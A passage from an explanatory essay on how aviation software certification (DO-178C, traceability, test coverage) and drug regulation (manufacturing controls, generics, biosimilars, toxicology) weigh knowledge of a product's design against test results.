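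The one-in-a-billion target comes from rough estimates. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a limit of one in ten million hours for all systems together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion hours.

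The agency has kept the 10⁻⁹ figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record. It also warns that a calculated rate that low is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The figure is a planning target for engineers, not a measurement of how reliable an airliner's systems are.

### Why design errors have no failure rate

The trim computer's rate of one false command in a million hours covers physical faults, such as an overheated chip or a corroded connector. Engineers can estimate these rates from the records of similar parts. A software mistake, such as a misplaced minus sign, is instead in every copy of the program from the first day, and it produces a wrong command whenever the triggering conditions arise. A spare computer running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment.

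The FAA separates errors from failures. An error is a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. It can cause a failure but does not count as one. In principle, engineers could still estimate how often the conditions that trigger an error arise and treat that as a failure rate, but Butler and Finelli showed that testing could not confirm a rate near 10⁻⁹.

Engineers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively and inspecting it directly, and the agency says they may still do so for simple systems. Exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states that it and its neighbouring systems can be in, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. For such systems the agency accepts *development assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation.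 The worse the possible effects, the more rigorous this work has to be. This guidance suggests that regulators do not rely on tests alone when they approve aircraft.

### What DO-178C requires at each level

For software, development assurance usually means following DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It sets objectives for each assurance level but rarely explains how meeting them makes the software safe. Working at NASA with the FAA's support, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried in *Explicate ’78* to reconstruct the missing reasoning as an *assurance case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. They kept closely to the standard's wording and avoided guessing at the motives behind it.

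Level E software, such as a passenger entertainment system, has no objectives to meet, but the FAA still expects the manufacturer to confirm that the software cannot interfere with anything that matters for safety.

At level D, engineers must first show that the software's *high-level requirements*, which state what it must do, agree with the requirements that the aircraft's designers gave it. They support this by checking that the high-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable to the designers' requirements. They must then show, mainly with tests, that the finished program meets the high-level requirements. These include tests with abnormal inputs and tests on the type of computer that the aircraft will carry. Engineers must also keep enough records to identify and rebuild the exact version they tested, which amounts to knowing the program's composition.

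Level D developers need to show little about how the code works inside, apart from confirming that any barriers between programs on a shared computer hold. Level D is the closest that DO-178C comes to black-box testing, but the testers still need a reviewed statement of the intended function.

At Level C, developers must also document the program's internal design. They write *low-level requirements*, detailed enough for a programmer to code from, and describe the *software architecture*, meaning the program's components and how they interact. Reviewers check that the low-level requirements agree with the high-level ones and that the source code agrees with the low-level requirements and the architecture. They also check that the algorithms are accurate, especially where a small change in input could make the output jump. Testers must cover the low-level requirements and measure whether their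 tests have run every statement in the code.

At level B, someone other than the author must make many of the checks. Holloway and Graydon list ten findings that now need this independence, including that the algorithms are accurate and that the source code meets its low-level requirements. Testers must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A requires independence for more of the checks and a stricter measure of test coverage. Developers must also check any machine code added by the compiler that they cannot trace to the source code.

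*Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway's earlier account of the same project, counts 26 objectives at level D, 63 at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. The 2018 reconstruction lists seven additions at level B, which would make the level C figure 62. On either count, about four-fifths of the increase from D to A comes at level C. Developers therefore have to document a program's internals if its failure could significantly reduce safety margins, even if that failure could not destroy the aircraft. Levels B and A mostly require stricter checks of that knowledge.

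Holloway and Graydon put the objectives on low-level requirements and architecture in a separate argument about confidence. A program could meet its high-level requirements even if nobody had written down the low-level ones. Holloway makes the same point about test coverage: a program may be correct even though the tests skipped some of its statements, but people have less reason to believe that it is. On this reading, knowledge of the inside matters because it supports predictions about situations that nobody tested, as the prior probability did in the earlier Bayesian example. A skeptic could reply that another source of equally strong confidence would be enough. DO-178C doesn't rule this out, since applicants may propose different activities for meeting its objectives, but they must still meet those objectives.

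### Following one requirement into the code

*Requirements traceability* is a recorded link from each requirement to the design, code and tests that meet it, and back again. A simplified chain for the imaginary trim system might run as follows:

1. The aircraft's designers require that a faulty angle sensor must not cause a trim runaway.
2. A high-level software requirement says that automatic trim must stop within 0.2 seconds if two angle sensors come to differ by more than five degrees.
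3. A low-level requirement says that the program must compare the sensors every 0.02 seconds and stop the trim after five consecutive disagreements.
4. A few lines of source code compare the readings, count the disagreements and switch off the trim.
5. Testers feed in five consecutive disagreements and check that the trim stops. They then feed in four, followed by an agreement, and check that it continues.

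A reviewer can read down the chain to see whether the team has built and tested everything the designers asked for, and can also check the timing. The fifth disagreement occurs no more than 0.1 seconds after the sensors start to differ, which leaves 0.1 seconds for the program to stop the motor.

The programmers added the rule about five disagreements, which the aircraft's designers had not requested, so that a momentary glitch would not switch off the trim. DO-178C calls such an addition a *derived requirement*, and the software team has to send it to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system. Those engineers may know something the programmers don't, for example that the stabiliser moves dangerously far in 0.1 seconds at high speed.

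Tracing code back up the chain to the requirements can expose code that no requirement explains. Suppose a reviewer finds a line that turns off the sensor comparison whenever the flaps are down, and no requirement mentions flaps. If the line is left over from another aircraft, the team should remove it. If it is there for a good reason that nobody recorded, such as sensors that disagree harmlessly during landing, the team has to write the missing requirement and have the safety engineers assess it. If it belongs to an optional feature that this airline has not bought, the team has to show that nothing can switch it on by accident.

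Tests based on the existing requirements might never reveal the line. A tester who didn't know that flaps mattered could run every sensor test with the flaps up and get the right answer each time.

### What a coverage gap reveals

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. Engineers must derive the tests from the requirements, because if they wrote tests just to reach the untested lines, they could get full coverage without learning why those lines were there.

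The strictest measure, which DO-178C requires at level A, is *modified condition/decision coverage*. Testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the program moves the stabiliser if the autopilot is on and the aircraft is out of trim, or if a pilot is pressing the trim switch. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

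| Test | A: autopilot on | B: out of trim | C: pilot's switch | Should the stabiliser move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and give different results, so changing A alone can change the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 2 and 4 for C.

The weaker measures would require fewer tests. Test 1 alone would run the statement that moves the stabiliser, and tests 1 and 2 together would produce both outcomes of the decision. Neither set of tests would show whether the pilot's switch works.

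If the tests derived from the requirements include only the first three, the coverage report will show that C has never affected the result. The testers may have overlooked a requirement about the pilot's switch, or there may be no such requirement, in which case someone has to explain why the code responds to the switch at all. The engineers can't tell which is true from the report, so they have to go back to the design.

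Full coverage does not prove that the code is right. Suppose a programmer misplaces the brackets and writes A and (B or C), so that the pilot's switch works only with the autopilot on. Test 4 would catch this, because the stabiliser would stay still. But the testers could have chosen a different fourth test, with the autopilot on, the aircraft in trim and the pilot pressing the switch. Those four tests would also satisfy the coverage rule, and the faulty program would pass them all. A reviewer who compared the code with its low-level requirement would have a good chance of noticing the mistake, and DO-178C requires that comparison from level C upwards.

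### Where tests carry more of the weight

The FAA explains that rules other than section 25.1309 govern the strength of the aircraft's structure and the way it flies. For example, section 25.1309 applies to a stall warning system but not to the aircraft's natural behaviour in a stall, which test pilots investigate by stalling the aircraft.

Manufacturers also mount an airframe in a rig and bend its wings with loads well above the highest they expect in service. They fire dead birds at windscreens and into running engines. Engineers calculate in advance what should happen, but a wing that breaks too early fails the test even if they calculated that it would hold. People who say regulators trust aircraft because of test results are partly right about these cases.

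But a structural test reveals more than a single software test does. If a wing survives one and a half times the greatest expected load, it will almost certainly survive half that load applied in the same way, because its response changes fairly smoothly with the force. A program, by contrast, can handle every number up to 32,767 and fail at 32,768. Engineers also use their knowledge of the structure to choose the loads most likely to break it. A single strength test still doesn't show whether cracks will grow over years of ordinary loads, so manufacturers have to assess fatigue separately.

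Testing also plays a large part in approving systems. A manufacturer has to show that the trim computer works despite vibration, lightning, fluctuating power and leaking fluids, and there are standard laboratory tests for many of these conditions. If engineers are unsure how badly a failure would affect the aircraft, they may have to find out in a simulator or in flight.

### Service history as evidence

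A manufacturer can sometimes use a record of safe flying in place of new analysis. If a system resembles one already in use, the FAA usually accepts the older system's satisfactory record for major failures, together with a review of the design and installation. The manufacturer has to identify the differences between the two systems and explain why the old record still applies. This is probably the closest the rules for important systems come to accepting a product because it has worked.

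The conditions are stricter for hazardous and catastrophic failures. A good record may be enough for a very simple, conventional system if both its design and its operating conditions closely match those of systems that many aircraft already use. For a complex system, the applicant must rigorously establish the similarity and show that the older design met the rule. This typically requires access to all the older system's design data.

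A company that bought a proven trim computer but had no access to its design would therefore struggle to use the computer's past record as evidence for a catastrophic failure condition. Ladkin and Littlewood's warning about relying on an operating system's past record applies here too.

### Does traceability produce understanding or paperwork?

An engineer can fill in a table of trace links without understanding the system, and an auditor can confirm that every box is filled without checking whether the entries make sense. If this is common, the rules require a lot of documentation but much less understanding of the design than they appear to.

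Holloway and Graydon's findings support this objection. Under DO-178C, documents should be complete, but no objective directly requires developers to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. A team could trace every requirement it wrote and still have forgotten one. How much proof of completeness an applicant must provide may depend on the assessor, which Holloway and Graydon suggest could explain some of the reported differences in the effort needed to win approval.

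They also found that the standard and its supporting documents seldom explain why a given set of objectives is sufficient. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less about why, and least about why particular objectives belonged at particular levels.

Much like the doctors who prescribed aspirin, the engineers who use DO-178C therefore believe that the procedure helps but can't fully explain why. Holloway points out that without knowing the reasons for past success, people cannot accurately predict whether it will continue. A later section examines whether the record shows that DO-178C works at all.

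The comparison with aspirin applies to the procedure and does not show that engineers are ignorant of the aircraft. Someone had to know what the trim system was for to write the requirement about disagreeing sensors, and how the sensors behave to choose five readings as the threshold. The links let people outside the team question those choices. They also force engineers to make decisions that a test would not, such as what to do about the unexplained line about flaps. At the higher levels, a second person has to make many of the checks, which makes it harder to get away with empty entries. Outside DO-178C, the FAA's guidance does ask engineers to confirm that a system's requirements are complete and correct.

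A gap in the trace links is good evidence that the engineers missed something, but a full set is only weak evidence that they understood the design.

### What DO-178C leaves to others

Under DO-178C, software counts as acceptably safe if there is evidence that it meets its requirements. Meeting requirements does not always make software safe, since a program can follow bad requirements exactly and cause a crash. Holloway and Graydon found that the argument holds only because DO-178C assumes that other people, following a separate process, have put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. This assumption is not obvious in the standard, and Holloway and Graydon think some of its critics have missed it.

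If an aircraft's designers required a trim system that relies on a single sensor, the programmers could implement, trace and test that requirement without error. The Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic trim function a later section examines, shows how much can depend on the designers' requirements.

Safety engineers also choose the software's level in the outside process. If they wrongly judge that a runaway would have only minor effects, the team will develop the trim program at level D and skip more than half of the objectives that apply at level A. Dangerous errors are then more likely to remain. Nothing in DO-178C would correct the classification.

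Holloway and Graydon question whether safety assessment and software development can stay so separate as software performs more of an aircraft's functions. They also warn that DO-178C would not be enough alone in fields where software developers write their own requirements, because it relies on someone else to get the system's requirements right.

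## What drug rules require people to know about composition and manufacture

A trial in which 3,000 patients take one tablet a day for a year uses about 1.1 million tablets. If the FDA approves the drug and a million people take it, they use almost that many every day. The trial results apply to these people only if the new tablets behave like the ones used in the trial, and the results can't establish that.

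Suppose a company found a warehouse full of unlabelled tablets, picked half of them at random, and showed in a flawless trial that they prevent migraines. Doctors would have good reason to trust the other half. But once those ran out, nobody could make more, or check whether a new tablet was the same as the old ones.

Regulators require a drug application to include a section on *chemistry, manufacturing and controls* (CMC), which describes what the product is, how it is made, and how each batch is kept the same. A factory can't make every tablet identical, so someone has to decide which differences matter and how large they can safely be. Aircraft software developers have an easier job here because they can copy a program exactly.

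### What a company must document about a tablet

The federal rule *Content and format of an NDA* (eCFR) requires a full description of the active ingredient and the finished product. The company must list every component used in manufacture, including those that do not remain in the tablet. Guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards, provide much of the detail.

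For an imaginary 50 mg tablet, chemists would first prove which molecule they have made. They might use mass spectrometry to weigh the molecule and nuclear magnetic resonance to find how its atoms are connected. They may also need to establish how the atoms are arranged in space, since mirror-image molecules can affect the body differently.

They then describe the method of synthesis and purification, which largely determines the impurities. Some starting material may be left over, and side reactions may produce unwanted substances. For a drug taken at 50 mg a day, the ICH guidelines generally expect a company to identify any impurity that makes up more than 0.10% of the active ingredient, or 50 micrograms a day. The limits are far lower for impurities that can damage DNA. A reviewer who knows the synthesis route can ask about a by-product that the company's tests were not designed to find.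 Such tests missed the contaminants in heparin and valsartan, two cases that a later section describes.

The company also sets a *specification*, a list of tests with limits that each batch must meet. It might require each tablet to contain 47.5 to 52.5 mg of the drug and to release most of it within 30 minutes in a laboratory bath. For some drugs, the specification also has to control particle size and crystalline form. The same molecule can form different crystals, and if one of them dissolves slowly, a tablet with the right amount of drug may still deliver too little to the blood.

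A company has to validate the laboratory methods it uses to test a drug against its specification, for instance by showing that they can distinguish the drug from its breakdown products. Suppose technicians measure the drug by how much ultraviolet light it absorbs, and its main breakdown product absorbs the same light. A tablet that had lost a tenth of its drug would still appear to be at full strength. Under the federal rule, the FDA can also request samples large enough for its own laboratories to run each test three times and check the company's methods.

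To justify an expiry date, the company stores batches under controlled conditions and measures how they change. If the tablet loses 0.15% of its original drug content each month, the content will reach a lower limit of 95% after about 33 months. The company would normally propose a shorter shelf life, because the estimate is uncertain and the loss may speed up.

The rule also requires the production record of each batch used in the main stability studies and in certain studies of how much drug reaches the blood. The company must submit either a proposed master record for commercial production, including the equipment, or a comparably detailed description of how it made a representative batch. Reviewers can then compare how the company made the tablets it tested with how it will make the ones it sells. If the company changes the tablet after the main trial, it usually runs a blood-level study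 to show that the old and new versions are equivalent.

### Why companies must control the process as well as test the tablets

A company that skipped most of this and only tested a sample of each batch before selling it would tend to miss rare contamination, as the earlier calculation showed. *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (GaBI Online, 2012) traces the loss of faith in relying on batch tests to the 1970s, when a series of contaminated bottles of injectable fluid led regulators and manufacturers to pay more attention to the manufacturing process.

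American law now requires *process validation*, which means showing with scientific evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces acceptable product. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) describes the approach the agency considers appropriate. *Guidance for Industry*, a 2008 draft of the same document, states the underlying principle that companies should design or build quality into a product because inspection and testing alone cannot adequately assure it.

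The work has three stages. Engineers first design the process and find out which materials and settings affect the result. They then check the equipment and make batches at commercial scale, sampling more than they normally would. After that they monitor routine production for drift.

Many companies used to treat three good batches in a row as sufficient proof that a manufacturing process was reliable. On its own this is very weak evidence, because a process that spoiled one batch in four would still produce three good ones 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). Three good batches are much stronger evidence if engineers already know what could spoil a batch and have controlled it, just as a clean software test means more when the assessor has good evidence about the design. The software company Kneat quotes a warning from the 2011 guidance that checking the equipment without also understanding the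 process "may not lead to adequate assurance of quality".

The ICH guideline on drug development, Q8, goes further with an approach called *quality by design*. The company starts from what the medicine has to do for the patient, works out which properties of the product matter for that, and then studies how the ingredients and process settings affect those properties.

For example, factories often wet the powder for a tablet to make it clump, then dry it. The drug may break down if too much water remains, and the tablets may crumble if too little does. Engineers might find that 40 to 60 minutes of drying works at 50°C, but only 25 to 35 minutes works at 60°C. They could miss how much the safe time depends on the temperature if they varied the time only at 50°C and the temperature only at 40 minutes. Q8 calls the region of combinations that give acceptable results a *design space*. Once regulators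 have approved it, the company can change the settings within it without asking for permission again. A company that understands its process well enough may also be able to release batches based on measurements taken during production instead of some tests on the finished tablets.

A design space is optional, and a company can instead keep to a narrow set of fixed settings. The knowledge involved can also be quite shallow, since engineers can map the safe drying times by trial and error without knowing how water breaks the drug down. They do look inside the process, though a skeptic could still reasonably call this black-box testing of a factory. They measure the powder after drying as well as the finished tablet, and vary one step to see what changes later. From this they learn which measurements to keep taking once production starts.

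### Generic drugs

A company that wants to sell a generic copy of an existing drug doesn't have to run a new trial to show that the drug works. It generally has to show that its product contains the same active ingredient in the same strength and form, and delivers equivalent amounts to the blood. It also needs its own manufacturing evidence. An older FDA draft on chemistry, manufacturing and controls made the same recommendations for generic applications as for new drug applications.

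In a typical blood-level study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both products at different times. Researchers take repeated blood samples and calculate the highest concentration and the total exposure over time. For each measure, they divide the generic's average by the original's. The generic passes only if the 90% confidence interval around each ratio lies between 80% and 125%. The limits are not equally far from 100% because they apply to a ratio. If one product gives 80% of the exposure of another, the second gives 125% of the exposure of the first.

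This rule is stricter than it sounds. A generic that gives 95% of the original's exposure, with an interval from 89% to 101%, passes on that measure. A generic that gives 88%, with an interval from 79% to 98%, fails, although its average is well inside the limits. A product whose true exposure was exactly 80% would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The FDA sets tighter limits for some drugs, such as the blood thinner warfarin, because a small change in dose can be dangerous.

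The generic company relies on the original trials, which showed that a particular molecule helped patients at particular blood levels. If its tablet produces nearly the same blood levels of that molecule, it should help too. This reasoning doesn't depend on knowing how the drug works, so it also applies to lithium.

Generic approval therefore supports neither the view that regulators insist on a mechanism of benefit nor the view that they judge drugs on outcomes alone. The FDA approves generics without asking whether they have made patients better. If it judged them only by outcomes, every generic would need its own efficacy trial, and arguably so would each new batch of the original. Testing still has a role, because chemists can't reliably calculate from a list of ingredients how a tablet will release its drug in the gut.

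Blood levels are less useful for drugs that act where they are applied, such as many skin creams and inhaled medicines. For these, a company may have to combine other measurements or run a trial that compares the effects on patients.

### Biologics and the case for dropping efficacy trials

Antibodies used as medicines are one kind of *biologic*, a drug made in living organisms. An antibody molecule has more than 20,000 atoms, compared with 21 in aspirin, and living cells have to make it. The cells attach chains of sugar to the protein, and the chains vary from one molecule to the next, so even a good batch is a mixture of slightly different molecules. Changes in the temperature or nutrients in the tank where the cells grow can alter the mixture.

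Chemists can measure a great deal about such a mixture, but they usually can't show that two batches are identical. Manufacturers therefore rely more heavily on controlling the process. They keep frozen stocks of a single cell line, specify how to grow the cells and purify the protein, and run tests during production.

This makes biologics harder to copy. The maker of a *biosimilar*, a near-copy of an approved biologic, doesn't normally have the original company's cells or production records, so it buys many batches of the original, measures how much they vary, and develops its own process to produce a protein that stays close to that range. For years regulators typically also wanted a trial comparing the two products' effects on patients. The FDA estimates that such a trial takes one to three years and costs $24 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA unveils 4th revision of draft guidance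 for looser biosimilar testing requirements*.

In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping the efficacy trial for biosimilars in most cases. According to the notice announcing the draft, *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025), laboratory comparison is generally more sensitive than an efficacy trial to differences between two products. The agency says it changed its view because of its experience with how such differences affect patients.

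A made-up example shows why this could be true. Suppose the copy binds to its target 10% less strongly than the original. If a laboratory measures each product ten times and the measurements typically vary by 5%, the difference between the averages will be uncertain by about 2 percentage points, so the laboratory will probably notice the gap. Now suppose the usual dose is high enough to make up for most of the weakness, so 58% of patients respond instead of 60%. A trial would need roughly 9,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and a trial with a few hundred would usually miss it.

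Laboratory tests can only detect differences that someone has decided to measure, though. A trial might detect the effect of a difference nobody thought of, if the effect was large. The FDA's conditions for skipping the trial address part of this concern. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA rethinks need for comparative efficacy studies for certain biosimilars*, the biosimilar and the original should each come from a cell line descended from a single cell, and both should be highly purified and possible to analyze thoroughly. Scientists should also generally understand how the original's measurable properties relate to its clinical effect, and laboratory tests should be able to assess those properties.

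The third condition is that researchers can usefully compare drug levels in people's blood. *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study requirements*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the agency may still want an efficacy trial for a product that acts locally. For instance, the amount of an eye injection that reaches the blood is a poor measure of its effect in the eye.

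Some tests in people remain even when all the conditions hold, because a patient's immune system may attack a foreign protein, and scientists can't fully predict this from its structure. Under Canada's new rules, the regulator also generally still expects a trial that measures drug levels in the blood and collects data on safety and immune reactions, according to Mondaq's *Health Canada Issues Revised Biosimilar Guidance Reducing Clinical Evidence Requirements*.

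### Did the new approach take hold?

Before the draft appeared, Citeline's *US FDA Unlikely To Issue Broad Biosimilar Guidance* reported that Sarah Yim, who heads the FDA's biosimilars office, had needed a lot of research to convince hesitant colleagues that insulin biosimilars could do without these trials. If FDA reviewers were reluctant even about insulin, a small protein that scientists have studied for a century, they probably did not regard laboratory similarity as an easy substitute for a trial.

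Companies responded largely in line with their interests. According to RAPS (2026), biosimilar makers broadly supported the draft, while PhRMA, which represents companies that develop new drugs, wanted to keep the trials for novel complex products. One of its examples was antibody-drug conjugates, which are antibodies with a toxic drug attached. PhRMA's argument has some merit, even though its members benefit when competitors face higher costs. A conjugate has more parts that can vary, including how many drug molecules each antibody carries, and scientists may know less about which variations matter.

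In March 2026, the FDA still listed the document as a draft, which does not bind the agency. That month it withdrew its 2015 guidance on the subject and proposed reducing blood-level studies, as RAPS's *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study* reports. The FDA had approved 82 biosimilars by then, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA releases updated guidance on biosimilar development*.

Practice has already changed, although the draft is not final. Bennett Jones' *Regulatory Changes Boost Biosimilars Development* (2026) reports that applicants typically no longer need a comparative efficacy trial in the United States, Europe or Canada. The law firm looked at 202 applications and approvals from 2023 to 2026 and found that more companies were filing without one. It will take longer to learn whether the resulting drugs work as well as those that went through such trials.

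### When a manufacturer changes its own process

The company that makes the original biologic faces a similar problem whenever it moves to a bigger tank or a new factory. It rarely repeats its main trials. Instead, it follows Q5E, a 2005 ICH guideline, and compares batches made before and after the change. The batches must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the company must know enough to predict that any remaining differences won't make the drug less safe or less effective. If laboratory data can't support that prediction, the company may have to study the new version in animals or patients.

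Suppose a new production tank lowers the amount of fucose, a sugar, on an antibody. Some cancer antibodies work partly by attracting immune cells that kill the tumour, and antibodies with less fucose attract these cells more strongly. The change could make such a drug more potent and perhaps more toxic. If another antibody works only by blocking a signalling molecule in the blood, the same change may hardly matter. The measured drop in fucose would be the same for both drugs, so the company could not judge whether it mattered without knowing something about how each drug acts.

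Biosimilar makers also change their manufacturing processes after approval. Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Q&A Guidance On Postapproval Manufacturing Changes* (2026) reports that the FDA issued final guidance on these changes in October 2026 and intends it to be consistent with Q5E.

Cell and gene therapies depend even more on the manufacturing process, because a batch may treat only one patient and testing uses up some of it. RTTNews' *FDA Issues Final Guidance For Cell And Gene Therapy Manufacturers* (2026) describes FDA recommendations that combine control of raw materials, tests during manufacture, and a laboratory check that each batch has biological activity matching its intended effect. Designing that last check requires at least a working theory of what the treatment does in the body.

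### Is this only knowledge of what the product is?

Someone who defends approval by testing could accept everything so far and say that it misses the point, because the FDA learns from CMC what is in the tablet and how the factory made it, but not why the tablet helps. London was writing about ignorance of why drugs help when he discussed aspirin and lithium.

The objection that data on composition and manufacture don't explain how a drug works is mostly right for ordinary tablets. A company can know the exact structure of its molecule without knowing how it relieves depression. The chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC) requirements are therefore not evidence that regulators demand an explanation of a drug's benefit.

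The objection is weaker for biologics. They have too many measurable properties for a company to treat every difference as equally serious, so it has to judge which ones affect patients. The Center for Biosimilars describes FDA advice to rank each property by its likely effect on the drug's performance, and to rank a property as higher risk if its effect is poorly understood. In Canada, according to Mondaq's *Health Canada Finalizes Biosimilar Guidance*, a biosimilar can receive all of the original's approved uses without separate justification if it is highly similar in the characteristics related to the mechanism of action.

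This is still far from a complete explanation. Scientists may know that an antibody with less fucose kills more tumour cells in a dish without knowing why only some patients respond to it. They need to understand enough of the causal chain to say which changes in the product would alter its effect.

Regulators also let companies use trials when they lack this understanding. A biosimilar maker that can't say how a property of its drug affects patients may be able to run an efficacy trial instead. This supports London's view that careful testing can make up for a missing explanation. But to run that trial, the company still has to show what it gave the patients and that it can make the same product again.

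## What drug rules require people to know about how a drug acts and harms

A company can win approval for a drug without knowing how it helps patients, but the rules require it to understand much more about how the drug might hurt them, because many serious harms are too rare or too slow to show up in a trial.

### Mechanism of action, "if known"

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA an application describing the planned trials and what it has learned in the laboratory. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IND content and format* (2011), the application must include a section on the "pharmacological effects and mechanism(s) of action of the drug in animals". The same sentence also covers how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the drug, and ends with "if known".

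Read strictly, "if known" might apply only to the second half of the sentence, but the FDA has read it more broadly. An older agency handbook, *Pharmacology/Toxicology Review*, puts "if known" before both items and adds that a summary without records of individual animals is usually enough.

The toxicology requirements in the same regulation have no such exception. The company must summarise the drug's toxic effects in animals and laboratory tests. Depending on the drug and the stage of testing, the summary covers short-term and long-term toxicity and effects on reproduction and the developing fetus. For each study that mainly supports the safety of the trial, the company must also submit full tables of data for reviewers to check. It must name the people who judged the drug reasonably safe to try.

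The rules for labels are similar. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires a label to summarise the drug's established mechanism of action. If nobody knows it, that subsection "must contain a statement about the lack of information". Current lithium labels, for example, state that the mechanism is unknown. The Code of Federal Regulations (1997) already contained the same requirement. In *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016), the FDA tells companies to leave out speculative claims about mechanism because they may mislead doctors.

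If a drug acts by a well-understood mechanism that could harm a fetus, its label must explain both the mechanism and the risk. A company whose drug stops cells dividing can't wait for reports of birth defects before warning pregnant women. Labels must also describe important interactions with other drugs, whether doctors have observed them or scientists have only predicted them.

Califf and London were therefore right about what the law requires on benefit. A company can tell the FDA, and later doctors, that it doesn't know how its drug works and still sell it.

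### What counts as proof that a drug works

Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The definition, quoted in FDA's revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), requires evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. Qualified experts must be able to conclude from that evidence that "the drug will have the effect it purports or is represented to have". The definition doesn't cover why the drug has that effect.

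A trial counts as well-controlled if it can separate the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. Most people with a cold feel better within a week or two, so a doctor who gave a useless pill to a hundred of them would see nearly a hundred recoveries. Researchers therefore compare treated patients with a similar group, usually chosen at random, and hide who received the drug.

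Even a randomised trial can give a misleading result. The FDA gives the example of a drug whose effects let many patients guess that they are taking it. If the trial measures how far they can walk in six minutes, those patients might try harder. Trial designers need to understand how the result could mislead them, even if they don't understand the drug.

A company relies on some knowledge of mechanism when it measures a *surrogate endpoint*, such as a blood test, instead of how patients feel or how long they live. Surrogates can make a trial shorter or smaller, but the company must have scientific evidence linking the surrogate to patients' health.

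### Predicting harms that a trial would miss

*Mechanistic toxicology* is the study of how a substance causes harm, and companies use it to look for dangers before they appear in people. Much of this work follows ICH guidelines. Most of it is testing, but toxicologists choose many of the tests because they already know a way drugs cause harm.

Companies first choose the animals. For an ordinary small molecule, a company usually needs one rodent species and one non-rodent species, preferably ones that break the drug down much as people do. For an antibody, the choice depends on the target. If the antibody attaches to a human receptor but not to the rat version, a rat could receive an enormous dose and show none of the effects the antibody would have through that receptor in people. ICH guidelines therefore ask for a species in which the drug is biologically active. Testing more rats would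 not help, for the same reason that more hours of ordinary running would not have revealed the hidden dependence on GPS in Ladkin and Littlewood's example.

Toxicologists also check whether a drug blocks the hERG channel, a pore through which potassium leaves heart cells as they reset after each beat. Blocking it can delay the reset and occasionally trigger a fatal rhythm. The antihistamine terfenadine did this. The liver normally removed it quickly, but it built up in some patients because they also took a medicine that blocked the enzyme responsible.

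If this happened to one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people would probably miss it. The guideline ICH S7B has companies test the drug on the channel and record the heart's electrical activity in animals. A companion guideline, E14, has them check whether the drug slightly delays the reset in people. The delay lengthens the QT interval, which lasts about 400 milliseconds, and an increase of around 5 milliseconds is enough to attract attention. Researchers can detect this in a few dozen volunteers, none of whom needs to develop a dangerous rhythm. They often give some of the volunteers an antibiotic known to lengthen the interval slightly, to show that the study could have found an effect.

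Verapamil, a common heart drug, blocks the hERG channel but rarely causes the dangerous rhythm, because it also blocks calcium channels, which seems to counteract the effect. A company that ruled out every hERG blocker would therefore reject some safe medicines.

Cancer is harder to study in a trial because it may take decades to develop. Under the ICH M7 guideline, chemists list the impurities that manufacturing could produce and check their structures for features known to damage DNA. They run each structure through two kinds of software, one based on rules written by experts and the other on statistical patterns in earlier results. If neither program flags the impurity, the company can usually treat it as an ordinary impurity. If either flags it, the company can test the impurity in bacteria or keep it below a strict limit.

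For a drug that people take for life, the usual limit is 1.5 micrograms a day. In the 50 mg tablet from the previous section, this is 0.003% of the active ingredient, about a thirtieth of the level at which a company must identify an ordinary impurity. The limit corresponds to a theoretical risk of one extra cancer for every 100,000 people exposed throughout their lives. No trial could confirm a risk that small. If researchers followed a million people for life, the impurity would add ten cancers to the 400,000 or so that might occur anyway, and chance alone could easily move that total by several hundred.

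The drug itself may also cause cancer. For medicines that patients take for a long time, companies have traditionally given the drug to several hundred rats for two years and counted the tumours. Since 2022, the guideline ICH S1B(R1) has let them propose skipping the rat study if other evidence already makes it clear that the drug is likely or unlikely to cause cancer in people. That evidence includes what the drug's target does in the body, what else the drug binds to, whether it damages genes, disturbs hormones or suppresses the immune system, and whether rats in a shorter study showed early changes in their tissues. Companies usually still have to run a study in mice.

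Some of the rat tumours were false alarms. Male rats make large amounts of a protein that people don't make in comparable amounts. When certain chemicals bind to this protein, it can build up in the kidney and eventually cause tumours. A toxicologist who only counted tumours would judge these chemicals dangerous, and would have to know how the tumours arose to see that people probably don't face the same risk.

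### Choosing the first human dose

Researchers have to choose the first human dose of a drug before anyone knows how people will react to it. The usual calculation, set out in FDA guidance from 2005, starts with the highest dose that caused no significant harm in animals.

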